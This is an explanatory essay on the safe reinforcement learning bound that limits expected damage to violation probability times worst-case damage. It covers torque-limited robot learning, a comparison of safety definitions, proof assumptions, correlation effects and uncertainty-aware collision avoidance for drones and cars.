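# Bounding expected damage by violation probability and worst-case damage

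## The damage bound and the problem it was made for

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely. Engineers often run a robot's early trials in a simulator, where dropping a cup does no damage. But a simulator never matches the world exactly. A real arm may have more friction or different damping than its simulated copy, so a behaviour that worked in simulation can fail on the first real attempt. The robot then has to keep learning among real objects and perhaps real people, and for a while it will break safety rules it has not yet learned to follow.

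The average damage a robot does is at most the probability that it breaks a safety rule multiplied by the largest damage it can do when it breaks one. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) used this bound in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* to decide how much torque, or turning force at the joints, a learning robot arm may apply.

### A cup of almonds

In the test task, a PR2, a research robot with two arms, had to swirl a full cup of almonds in a horizontal circle without tilting it. Every 50 milliseconds, one *time step*, the controller read the angles and speeds of the left arm's joints and the orientation of the hand, then chose a torque for each of seven joints. A small neural network served as the *policy*, the rule that turns these readings into actions. After each step the learning algorithm received a *reward*, a number that was higher when the swirling was smooth and horizontal.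 An *episode* lasted 200 steps, or ten seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less.

That goal does not protect the almonds, so Held and colleagues added a *constraint* that the angle between the hand and straight down must stay below a limit, the largest tilt that carries no risk of spilling. A *violation* is any breach of the constraint, even if nothing spills. *Damage*, written d, is a non-negative number that measures the harm, here the almonds on the floor. The only link the bound needs between the two is that damage never occurs without a violation.

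Write p for the violation probability, which the 2017 paper calls the unsafety rate and measures as the fraction of time steps with too much tilt. Write d_max for the worst-case damage, the most that one time step with a violation can cause. Then

E[d] ≤ p × d_max,

where E[d] is the expected damage, the probability-weighted average per time step. Suppose the cup tilts too far in one step out of ten, and no such step can spill more than two almonds. On average the robot loses at most 0.2 almonds per step. (The derivation is a few lines long and comes in the next section.)

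The operator chooses a damage threshold D, the largest acceptable expected damage. Held and colleagues suggest that for a self-driving car, it might be fewer than 0.1 expected major accidents per 100 million miles. Keeping p × d_max below D is enough to respect the threshold. The operator can't directly lower the violation probability p, because it depends on what the robot has learned so far, but can lower the worst-case damage d_max immediately by reducing the torque.

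A robot that still errs often may be allowed to operate if its errors can do little damage. Even if it violates the constraint at every step (p = 1), it stays within budget as long as d_max is no larger than D. Held and colleagues start the arm at low torque and let it use more only after it has violated the constraint less often in its new surroundings. At low torque, the arm takes longer over every task and usually earns less reward. The method also assumes that an unsafe movement does less harm at low torque than the same movement at high torque. This seems right for a cup of almonds, but the paper does not measure it.

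### Why a penalty was not enough

The obvious alternative is a penalty method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot crosses the limit. In the 2017 paper the penalty is λ × (excess tilt)², so doubling the excess tilt quadruples the penalty, and a cup within the limit incurs none. The designer can get the final policy to respect the constraint by raising the weight λ during training and moving the threshold at which penalties begin towards the true limit.

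The guarantee covers only the final policy. Learning has *converged* when further training no longer changes the policy much, and until then a penalty method does not limit the number of violations. This is hard to avoid because the robot learns from fines, and it is fined only after a violation. Violations in a simulator don't matter, but any one of them might break something on a real arm. Held and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on safe exploration, which guaranteed that its constraints were met at the optimal solution but did not analyse the steps leading to it.

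García and Fernández (2014) observed in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a robot with no prior knowledge of its task, trying actions at random, has to visit a harmful state before it can label the state harmful. A helicopter exploring this way may crash again and again. They proposed starting with a mediocre but safe controller, adding small random variations to its actions, and handing control back to it whenever the machine reaches a state unlike any in its memory.

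That works if a safe controller exists. Held and colleagues wanted to cover cases where the starting policy may be unsafe, since a policy trained in simulation has not yet been shown to be safe in the real world. They also didn't think a fenced-off training area solved the problem, because a robot meant to work around people would train there without them and might behave differently when it met them.

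### Three other definitions of safety

Held and colleagues define safety as a limit on expected damage. Researchers had other definitions available, and they disagree about what counts as harm.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use a definition of risk that Geibel first gave in 2001. Some states of a process are marked as *error states*, which end the run, and the risk of a policy is the probability that a run ends in one of them. The aim is to earn the highest return while keeping that probability under a ceiling set by the user. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode above some temperature or pressure. They object to the alternative of subtracting a huge number from the plant's return for each explosion, arguing that it is inappropriate when lives are at stake and leaves the probability of an explosion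 unknown. García and Fernández adopted error states for tasks such as parking a car and hovering a helicopter, where an error state ends the episode with damage or injury to the machine or to something around it.

Geibel and Wysotzki also prove that their risk equals the expected penalty when a run that ends in an error state is penalized 1 and any other run 0. In the damage bound, this means that every error does damage of exactly 1, so d_max is 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. The risk therefore gives a scratched bumper and a fatal crash the same weight if both are error states.

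A limit on *expected cumulative cost* can be finer. Each step carries a cost, which can be 0 or 1 or graded by severity, and the average total over an episode must stay below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular formulations. It attributes the popularity to the total cost having the same mathematical form as the return, which lets an algorithm handle both through a single weighted sum. Held and colleagues' requirement, E[d] ≤ D, belongs to this family, but they check it using p × d_max instead of waiting to measure damage during learning, and they want the limit to hold in every round of training.

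The strictest definition bans violations outright. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, require every transition from one state to the next to lie in a permitted set *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. They consider limits on averages unsatisfactory for safety-critical uses. Their learner receives a "damage" signal that takes only the values 0 and 1, so it records whether something went wrong but not how badly.

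A ban of this kind applies to the finished policy, and the learner may still have to do harm to discover what is forbidden. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) concede that a learner without a model of its surroundings can't avoid unsafe events during training, so they limit its exposure to them instead. Their simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The algorithm drops a machine the first time it causes damage. A machine that fails once in a hundred pulls takes a hundred pulls on average to find, and each bad machine does its damage once before it is dropped. Whether that is tolerable depends on the size of the damage, which the 0/1 signal doesn't include.

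In an invented example, two policies each swirl a cup of sixty almonds. In one episode out of ten, each policy tilts the cup too far once. When this happens, the slow policy spills one almond on average and never more than three, while the fast policy spills twenty on average and sometimes the whole cup. All quantities are counted per episode, and D is set at half an almond.

| Definition of safety | Slow policy | Fast policy |
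|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error state (excess tilt) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost, 1 per violation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost, in almonds | 0.1 | 2 |
| No violation, with probability one | fails | fails |
| Damage bound, p × d_max | 0.3 | 6 |

The two policies score the same under the error-state definition and the 0/1 cost, and both fail under the ban. Only the last row and the cost in almonds distinguish them, and under each of these the slow policy passes and the fast one fails.

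Of those two, the average loss in almonds is more accurate. The slow policy loses an average of 0.1 almonds per episode, while the bound guarantees only that it loses no more than 0.3. But the bound can be used without observing spills. Learning the fast policy's average spill requires letting it spill many times, since nine episodes in ten provide no information about that average. The maximum spill of sixty almonds is known before the first attempt, because the cup holds no more.

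### Which definitions are in use now

Work from 2025 and 2026 still divides along lines similar to the older split between error states and the 2017 bound. Papers usually start from a limit on expected cumulative cost, often to improve on it. *SteinGate* (2026) raises the common objection that a policy can meet a limit on the average by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. It instead uses a cost function that gives special weight to chosen parts of the cost distribution, such as the worst outcomes. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, want the constraint to hold at every time step, because a policy can break it at single steps and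 still keep its total under the limit.

The objection about averages also applies to the damage bound, since expected damage is an average. The objection is weaker when an enforced limit keeps d_max low, because then even a rare failure cannot cause more damage than d_max. A limit on expected cost alone does not cap the damage from a single failure.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states in it. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 0.05, but the reverse is not true, because a policy may go wrong in very few episodes and then stay in unsafe states for hundreds of steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress that limits on averages and limits on probabilities are not equivalent.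 They built a method that accepts either and used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the almost-sure definition to language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They give a model's answer a safety budget, subtract from it as the text grows, and put a very large penalty on any continuation that exhausts it. They prove safety with probability "approaching one" under their assumptions. In their experiments, the safety rate was 100% with one model and 91.04% with another, so the practical system did not always meet the definition.

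In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) find no single definition of safety for robots that press, cut or insert things. One group of definitions limits contact force, for instance to five newtons on a cable, or the energy a robot can put into its surroundings. These definitions are similar to the 2017 torque limit because they restrict the damage a bad contact can do.

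The complaint about convergence also persists in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which notes that many algorithms for expected-cost limits are safe "only at convergence" and requires every policy that runs during learning to meet the limit. Its guarantee needs, in advance, a model of the robot's dynamics with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics the model leaves possible. Mestres and colleagues can start from an unsafe policy, but then they show only that the excess over the limit shrinks during training, down to a margin set by estimation error. Held and colleagues' approach can also start without a safe policy, but it needs a figure for the worst damage a violation can do at a given torque, and a torque low enough that the damage stays within D even if violations are constant.

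## Proving the inequality and what it assumes

The proof sorts units of operation, such as time steps or episodes, into those with a violation and those without. Write U for the event that a violation occurs, so that P(U) = p. By the law of total expectation, the overall average is the average within each group, weighted by how likely the group is:

E[d] = P(U) × E[d | U] + P(not U) × E[d | not U].

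The vertical bar means "given that", so E[d | U] is the mean severity, the average damage in units that contain a violation. By assumption, a unit without a violation does no damage. The second term is therefore zero, which leaves

E[d] = p × E[d | U].

So far this is an equation. The inequality comes from replacing the mean severity with the worst case. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so E[d | U] ≤ d_max, and

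E[d] ≤ p × d_max.

Held and colleagues reach the same result with integrals, but they write the middle step loosely. They justify dropping the second term by setting p(d | not U), the probability of damage d without a violation, equal to zero. Taken literally, this rules out every amount of damage, including zero, so the probabilities would no longer add up to one. The proof instead requires that d = 0 whenever there is no violation, and this correction does not change the result.

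A shorter proof, which makes some later questions easier, compares two ledgers. The first records the actual damage in each unit. The second records d_max for each unit with a violation and zero for every other unit. Each entry in the second ledger is at least as large as the matching entry in the first, so the average damage is at most the second ledger's average, which is p × d_max. Because the comparison is entry by entry, it holds whatever causes the violations and however they cluster.

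### How far the bound overstates

The bound equals expected damage only if every violation does the maximum damage. Otherwise it overstates expected damage by the factor d_max / E[d | U]. That factor is 3 for both almond policies in the earlier table (3 ÷ 1 for the slow policy, 60 ÷ 20 for the fast one), but it can be far larger. If most violations spill nothing and a few spill all sixty almonds, the mean might be half an almond, and the bound would then be 120 times the expected damage.

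Part of the excess comes from violations that do no harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. Its proof also starts from the law of total expectation. In the terms used here, the last two factors are the chance that a violation does any damage and the average damage when it does, and their product is the mean severity. Suppose a software agent issues refunds and a human reviewer stops nine out of ten bad ones. If the average bad refund that gets through costs a quarter of the permitted maximum, the bound is 10 × 4 = 40 times the expected damage.

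The operator could recover some of that by multiplying the bound by 0.1 to account for the reviewer. But the reviewer becomes part of the safety argument, and someone has to show that the reviewer works. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorizing AI systems, gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The raw counts suggest that the safeguard removes 96% of the harm. After allowing for the small samples, Srivastava credits it with removing only 59%.

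It is also a mistake to treat the bound as an equation and solve it for the probability of failure. Srivastava and Sah do this for Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They set $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the probability of failure, 0.9 is their estimate of how automated the system was, and $500 million is the estimated maximum exposure. Solving for P(F) gives about 0.98, which they interpret as near-certain failure per deployment. This doesn't follow, because the $440 million is one realized loss, not an expected loss, and the $500 million is a maximum used in place of a mean. The loss was 88% of the estimated worst case, but that is almost no evidence of how often such deployments fail.

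### Damage without a violation

In the almond task, the choice of tilt limit makes "no damage without a violation" nearly true by construction. Someone could still knock the arm while the cup is level. If r is the largest damage that a unit without a violation can cause, the second term of the proof returns and the bound becomes

E[d] ≤ p × d_max + (1 − p) × r.

This correction can raise the bound substantially, because 1 − p is usually close to one and so nearly all of r is added. With p = 0.01 and d_max = 1,000, the original bound is 10. Setting r = 5 raises it to 14.95, and r = 50 raises it to 59.5. Most of that last figure comes from units in which the system followed its rules. An operator who knows how often damage occurs without a violation can get a tighter bound. If such damage occurs in one unit in a thousand, the extra term for r = 50 is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05.

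Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure. Srivastava dropped the assumption in *R-BED*, where he adds separate terms for two other routes to harm. A system may meet every stated requirement and still hurt someone, or a person may misuse it. Each route has its own probability and severity. He warns that the probability of misuse is unstable, since people respond to the system and its safeguards, so an estimate holds only for the version and the level of effort in the test. (The procedure itself is a proposal that he has not validated empirically.)

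The operator can instead widen the definition of a violation. A stricter tilt limit would catch more of the cases in which a jolt spills almonds, so r would fall. But the arm would also break that limit more often, so p would rise. If the definition is wide enough to cover everything that could do harm, the assumption holds trivially, and p may be close to one.

### A maximum that is finite and true

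Few hazards have a ceiling as obvious as the capacity of a cup, so d_max usually comes from a severity cap, and caps can fail. Suppose the operator enforces a cap c that damage occasionally exceeds. Then

E[d] ≤ p × c + (probability of exceeding c) × (average excess over c).

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks and a spending limit caps each loss at $200. The simple bound is then $4 per task. If the limit fails in one violation out of 10,000, and the loss then exceeds $200 by an average of $1 million, the probability of such a failure per task is 0.02 × 0.0001, or two in a million. These failures add $2 per task, which is a third of the new $6 bound.

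If the average excess is also unknown, we can't use the formula to calculate expected damage. Some theoretical distributions of severity have tails so heavy that their average is infinite. Expected damage is then infinite for any p above zero, and only an enforced ceiling on severity makes it finite.

An operator with good data on past damage may not need to know the maximum damage, d_max. The equation E[d] = p × E[d | U] doesn't depend on d_max, so any trustworthy upper limit on mean severity, E[d | U], can replace d_max in the bound.

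### One scale for damage

The proof treats the damage d as a single number. This works when all the damage is of one kind, but an agent with access to customer accounts might lose money, expose private records and break a regulation in the same session. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed records into dollars, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They instead describe harm as a list of numbers, one for each kind of harm.

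The bound extends to such a list easily. The violation probability stays the same, and each kind of harm k gets its own worst case and its own threshold:

p × d_max,k ≤ D_k for every k.

If the refund agent has p = 0.02 and a violation can cost at most $200 and expose at most one record, the expected damage per task is at most $4 and 0.02 records. These bounds don't require putting a dollar value on a record. Choosing the thresholds still takes a value judgement, but a saving in dollars can no longer offset an exposed record.

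Some harms can only be ranked, for example as minor, serious or severe. Srivastava advises against coding these ranks as 1, 2 and 3 and averaging them, and suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a stated level instead. This amounts to using the bound with damage set to 1 at or above that level and 0 below it. Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible catastrophes similarly, setting a limit on their probability that no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding.

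Held and colleagues assume that worst-case damage is proportional to the torque limit and set the constant of proportionality to 1, so their thresholds are in newton-metres, the unit of torque. Converting a threshold into almonds would require the actual constant, which they didn't measure.

### The same unit and the same conditions

Both factors have to refer to the same unit. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests and pays 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrongly. Its violation probability is 0.002 per request or 0.02 per refund, and either works if the damage and the threshold use the same denominator. An operator who multiplies the probability per request by the worst loss and compares the result with a budget per refund will think the agent is ten times safer than it is.

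If each step has violation probability p, the chance that an episode of T steps contains at least one violation is at most T × p. If the steps are also independent, the chance is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^T. When p is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles this probability. With p = 0.004, it is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24 steps. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but incorrectly write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when the risk per step is small.

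A unit can also be too short. A cup may tilt too far in one 50-millisecond step and be upright again before the almonds land, so the damage falls in a step without a violation. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a more serious example, in which a car has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that a violation always follows within some fixed number of steps. If the operator counts only the collision as a violation, a speed limit that takes effect then is too late, because the damage depends on the speed several steps earlier. The unit should be long enough to contain both the mistake and its consequences. Otherwise, the operator can assign the damage to the step where the mistake began and use the limits in force at that step.

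The two factors must also apply to the same operating conditions. Held and colleagues write both p and d_max as functions of the policy and the torque limit, since changing either input can affect both factors. A violation rate measured at low torque is weak evidence of the rate at high torque, so multiplying it by the high-torque d_max doesn't give a valid bound.

### Severity bands

One rare kind of violation often sets d_max for all of them. Suppose p = 0.02 and d_max = 5,000, so the bound is 100. On closer inspection, most violations turn out to involve a permission that can't do more than 200 in damage. They account for 0.019 of the probability, and only the remaining 0.001 involves a permission that could do 5,000. Applying the bound to each band separately and adding the results gives

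0.019 × 200 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 3.8 + 5 = 8.8.

The bound is now less than a tenth of what it was, though the system hasn't changed. In general, if the bands have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and caps d₁, d₂, …, expected damage is at most p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … . The ledger proof still works, with each violation entered at the cap for its band. A violation that fits two bands counts twice, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

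The tighter bound depends on knowing how the total violation probability is split between the bands. The rare band contributes 5 of the 8.8, although only one violation in twenty falls in it. If its true probability were 0.003 and the total were still 0.02, the bound would be 18.4, more than twice as high. Telling 0.001 from 0.003 takes many observations. Each cap must also be a real limit on the damage a violation in that band can do. Sorting past incidents by the damage they did doesn't show that the next incident in the "small" group will stay under its cap.

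*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar sum for AI misuse. For each attack pathway, expected harm is the volume of attacks times the probability of success times the harm per success. The total increase due to AI is the sum over pathways of harm with AI minus harm without it. This subtraction works for estimates but not for upper bounds. If harm with AI is at most 50 and harm without it is at most 40, the increase could be as much as 50, since harm without AI might be zero. Bounding the increase requires an upper bound on harm with AI and a lower bound on harm without it.

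### Adding up over time

Expected values add. Over N units of operation, expected total damage is therefore at most

N × p × d_max,

whether or not the units are independent. If the probability or the cap changes from one unit to the next, the operator adds up the separate products. Srivastava states the same rule for losses from different sources and notes that dependence matters for everything beyond the mean.

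A damage threshold that seems strict for a 50-millisecond step may allow a lot of damage to accumulate over an afternoon. The earlier bound of 0.2 almonds per step, for example, adds up to 40 almonds over a 200-step episode.

If the operator shuts the system down permanently after its first violation, total damage can't exceed d_max however long the system runs, because at most one unit contains a violation. Expected total damage is then at most d_max times the probability that a violation ever occurs. The bound requires the operator to notice the violation before the next unit begins.

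Correlation between violations doesn't change the expected total damage, but it can greatly change how the total is distributed. For example, if 1,000 units each have a violation probability of 0.01 and every violation does exactly 100 in damage, the expected total is 1,000. If the violations are independent, about ten will occur, and the total will be between 100 and 2,000 in more than 99% of runs. If a single shared fault causes them all at once, the total is 100,000 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. An operator with a reserve of 5,000 would almost certainly survive the independent case but would have a 1% chance of ruin in the correlated one.

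Engineers call shared faults *common-cause failures*. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list vibration, contamination, flooding and fire among the causes, and note that these failures can often outweigh random hardware faults. For software, the shared cause could be a faulty update that reaches every copy at once. Srivastava therefore asks for a *stressed loss* as well as the expected loss. The stressed loss is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, with no probability attached. In the example it would be 100,000.

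### When the two factors move together

The same event can make a violation more likely and more damaging. An attacker who tricks a software agent into breaking its rules may also choose the moment when the agent has access to the most money. Suppose a system spends 99% of its time in calm conditions and 1% in hostile ones, and every violation does the most damage possible under the conditions at the time.

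| Conditions | Share of time | p | d_max | p × d_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 99% | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Average over time | | 0.00599 | 109.9 | 50.01 |

The correct expected damage is about 50, the average of the products. Multiplying the two averages, 0.00599 × 109.9, gives about 0.66, which is too low by a factor of 76 because 109.9 is the damage cap averaged over time instead of over violations. Conditions are calm and the cap is low 99% of the time, but violations are rare then. About 83% of violations happen in hostile conditions, so the average cap per violation is about 8,349. Multiplying that by 0.00599 gives 50 again.

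Multiplying the average p by the overall maximum gives 0.00599 × 10,000, or about 60. This is a little higher than the expected damage, so the bound holds. It holds even when the probability of a violation is correlated with the damage, because the second ledger in the proof records every violation, calm or hostile, at 10,000, and a constant can't be correlated with anything. Ferson and colleagues make the related point that, in risk calculations generally, dependence between two inputs usually stops mattering if the analyst knows one of them only as a range.

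The operator still needs the right p. Estimating it from a month of calm operation would give p = 0.001 and a bound of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, far below the true expected damage of 50. The worst-case form holds even when the factors are dependent, but it can't correct for hostile conditions missing from the record. Even a correct overall average may not be enough, because a system that meets a threshold of 60 on average can still do 5,000 in expected damage per unit during an attack. An operator who cares about those periods should require p × d_max ≤ D in each condition separately.

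This problem has a long history in terrorism risk analysis, where a standard formula multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among the three. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that the missing correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks. This happens when the system in the table is compared with a steady one that has p = 0.01 and d_max = 500 at all times. The product of averages is 5 for the steady system and 0.66 for the other, so the steady one looks worse, although its expected damage is a tenth of the other's. (Worst-case bounds can also misrank systems, because they overstate the expected damage of some more than others, but they are never below the true value.) The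 same error may affect risk estimates for AI agents. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the product of averages was less than half the true expected loss.

Dependence can also affect p. Suppose a violation requires two safeguards to fail, and they fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. If the failures are independent, p is 0.02. If whatever defeats the stronger safeguard always defeats the weaker one too, p is 0.1. Unless someone has demonstrated independence, Srivastava uses the more cautious 0.1, which makes the damage bound five times higher.

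Conditional probabilities solve most of this problem. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate the three terrorism factors conditionally and still multiply them, as the proof does with p × E[d | U]. The committee was still concerned about feedback, where a decision about one factor changes another. Its example is flood control, where better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so a flood does more damage when it comes. A severity cap can have similar effects. If the refund agent's limit drops from $200 to $50, a fraudster may submit four requests instead of one, which raises the violation rate per request. The old p is then out of date, and the operator can't assume that cutting d_max to a quarter cuts the bound to a quarter.

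An operator without a trustworthy estimate of p under attack can set p to 1. The bound is then d_max per unit, and it holds whatever the attacker does, provided the damage cap holds and the operator limits how many units the attacker can trigger.

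## Trading violation rate against severity under one threshold

Rearranging the requirement p × d_max ≤ D gives a rule for each factor:

p ≤ D / d_max  and  d_max ≤ D / p.

The rule for p gives the reliability the system must reach. It is useful when something the operator can't change, such as a vehicle's weight, fixes the worst-case damage. The rule for d_max is useful when the operator has an estimate of p and can adjust a severity cap.

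Take a delivery robot with a threshold of 2 euros of expected damage per trip.

| Cap on damage per trip | Highest permitted violation probability |
|---|---|
| 2 euros or less | 1 |
| 20 euros | 0.1 |
| 200 euros | 0.01 |
| 2,000 euros | 0.001 |

These limits form a hyperbola on a graph of violation probability p against the cap, and every point on or below it satisfies the threshold. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, along which p falls by a factor of ten whenever the cap rises by a factor of ten. The line ends at p = 1, where the cap is 2 euros. If the cap is 2 euros or less, every violation probability satisfies the threshold.

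The bound is much more sensitive to errors in p at the high-damage end of the curve. If the true violation probability is 0.001 higher than the operator thinks, the bound rises from 2 euros to 2.02 with a 20-euro damage cap, but from 2 euros to 4 with a 2,000-euro cap.

Raising the cap may also raise p, since a faster or stronger robot can make mistakes that a slower or weaker one can't. Suppose the delivery robot's violation probability is proportional to its cap, and is 0.01 when the cap is 50 euros. The highest safe cap is then 100 euros, where p is 0.02 and the bound equals the threshold of 2 euros. Using the original p of 0.01 in the rule d_max ≤ D/p would give a cap of 200 euros, but p would be 0.04 at that cap and the bound would be 8 euros, four times the threshold. Before raising the torque limit, Held and colleagues predict how much p might increase.

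### What extra speed costs

Engineers usually cap speed or force instead of damage itself, so they need a *damage law* that relates the two. A simple family of laws is d_max = αvᵏ, where v is the speed limit, α is a constant and k is an exponent. The rule for p becomes

p ≤ D / (αvᵏ).

Doubling the speed therefore requires p to fall by a factor of 2ᵏ. If the delivery robot can do 50 euros of damage at 1 metre per second, it may violate its constraint on at most 4% of trips. At 2 metres per second, the limit is 2% under a linear law (k = 1), 1% under a squared law (k = 2) and 0.5% under a cubic law (k = 3). If the robot's violation probability falls to a tenth, it can go ten times faster under a linear law, but only about 3.2 times faster under a squared law.

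Held and colleagues assumed a linear law for torque but noted that their method would work with other laws. The choice of law affects the limits the method produces. Suppose an operator measures worst-case damage of 50 euros at 1 metre per second and extrapolates linearly to 200 euros at 4 metres per second. If damage actually grows with the square of speed, the worst case is 800 euros, and a robot with a violation probability of p = 0.01 has an expected damage bound of 8 euros instead of 2.

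It is safer to measure the damage at the highest speed the robot will use. If damage grows with the square or cube of speed, a straight line from zero to that measurement overstates the damage at every lower speed. The robot will be slower than it needs to be at first, but it will stay within the threshold.

Some damage doesn't follow a power law. A glass panel may survive any force below a certain level and shatter above it. Capping force just below that level keeps the panel intact however often violations occur, but with a slightly higher cap, a single violation could cost the panel's full price.

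### Squared speed as a penalty

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used a squared law for a drone and a small car that learned to avoid obstacles. The robots had to collide with things to learn what leads to a collision, and the researchers aimed to keep the early collisions slow.

A neural network receives a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and produces a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts the score into a probability that the robot will collide during the planned movement. A network can be confidently wrong about a scene unlike any in its training data, so Kahn and colleagues train several networks, each on a different random resample of the data. They also switch off random parts of each network when it makes predictions. The predictions tend to agree in familiar scenes and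 to differ in unfamiliar ones, and their spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. The collision probability used for planning is

P = L(mean of f + s × standard deviation of f),

where the designer chooses s, the allowance for uncertainty. With a mean score of −3 and no allowance, P is about 5%. If the standard deviation is 2 and s = 1, the score becomes −1 and P rises to about 27%. Kahn and colleagues make the adjustment before applying the logistic function because that function is nearly flat for very low scores. Networks that disagree widely about such scores would all give probabilities close to zero, which would hide the disagreement.

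The total cost of a plan is then

task cost + P × λv²,

where v is the robot's speed and λ is a penalty weight. The task cost is higher the further the robot is from its target speed. At each step the planner calculates the total for every plan in a fixed list, carries out the first movement of the cheapest plan, and starts again. If P is high, a slow plan wins, because slowing down reduces the squared term. If P is low, the robot can go at nearly its target speed. Unlike the tilt penalty in the almond task, this one applies before anything has gone wrong.

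In simulation, the drone had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder 20 centimetres in radius. Kahn and colleagues ran each setting five times, with 20 rounds of 20 training flights. With no allowance for uncertainty, the drone ended close to its target speed but had high-speed collisions during training. With an allowance, the collisions were slower, but too large an allowance reduced final performance.

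To test whether any change that made the drone more cautious would have had the same effect, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone worse at its task and no safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. The uncertainty estimates therefore did more than slow the drone down everywhere. Raising the penalty weight λ without allowing for uncertainty didn't make training safer either.

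The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, learned to fly around one obstacle with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second. It began with six human demonstrations, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the learning algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. Over five runs per setting, using s = 2 instead of s = 0 substantially reduced collisions, especially at higher speeds, but the drone took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse.

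The one-tenth-scale car had a target speed of 1.2 metres per second and was allowed to crash at full speed. Each run included about 15 minutes of driving. With s = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with s = 0, and it reached similar speeds. Both versions finished almost 70% of their drives without a collision. The 13% reduction is weak evidence because there were only two runs per setting. The experiments also recorded the vehicles' speeds at impact but not the resulting damage, so they didn't test the squared damage law.

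The method does not guarantee that the true collision probability is below P. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may fail catastrophically if the uncertainty estimates are too optimistic, and that it will be "perpetually scared" and perform badly if they are too pessimistic.

### A penalty weight compared with a threshold

A simplified version of this cost shows how a penalty differs from a limit. Let v* be the target speed and c the weight on falling short of it. The robot chooses v to minimize

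c(v* − v)² + λPv².

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so c(v* − v) = λPv, which gives

v = cv* / (c + λP).

The robot goes at full speed if P = 0 and slows down as P rises. If we measure damage in units of v², expected damage is at most Pv². Substituting the chosen speed gives

Pv² = (c²v*²/λ) × λP / (c + λP)².

The last fraction is largest when λP = c, where it equals 1/(4c). Whatever the value of P, then,

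Pv² ≤ cv*² / (4λ).

The penalty therefore implies a ceiling on expected damage, and a designer can set that ceiling to D by choosing λ = cv*²/(4D). Alternatively, the designer can impose the threshold directly and let the robot go as fast as the threshold allows, at the lower of v* and √(D/P). The table compares the two approaches for c = 1, v* = 2 and D = 0.1, which give λ = 10.

| P | Speed with penalty | Pv² with penalty | Speed with threshold | Pv² with threshold |
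|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.033 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.033 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Both methods stay within the limit. The penalty makes the robot slower except at P = 0.1, where both methods give the same speed, and it usually leaves part of the damage budget unused.

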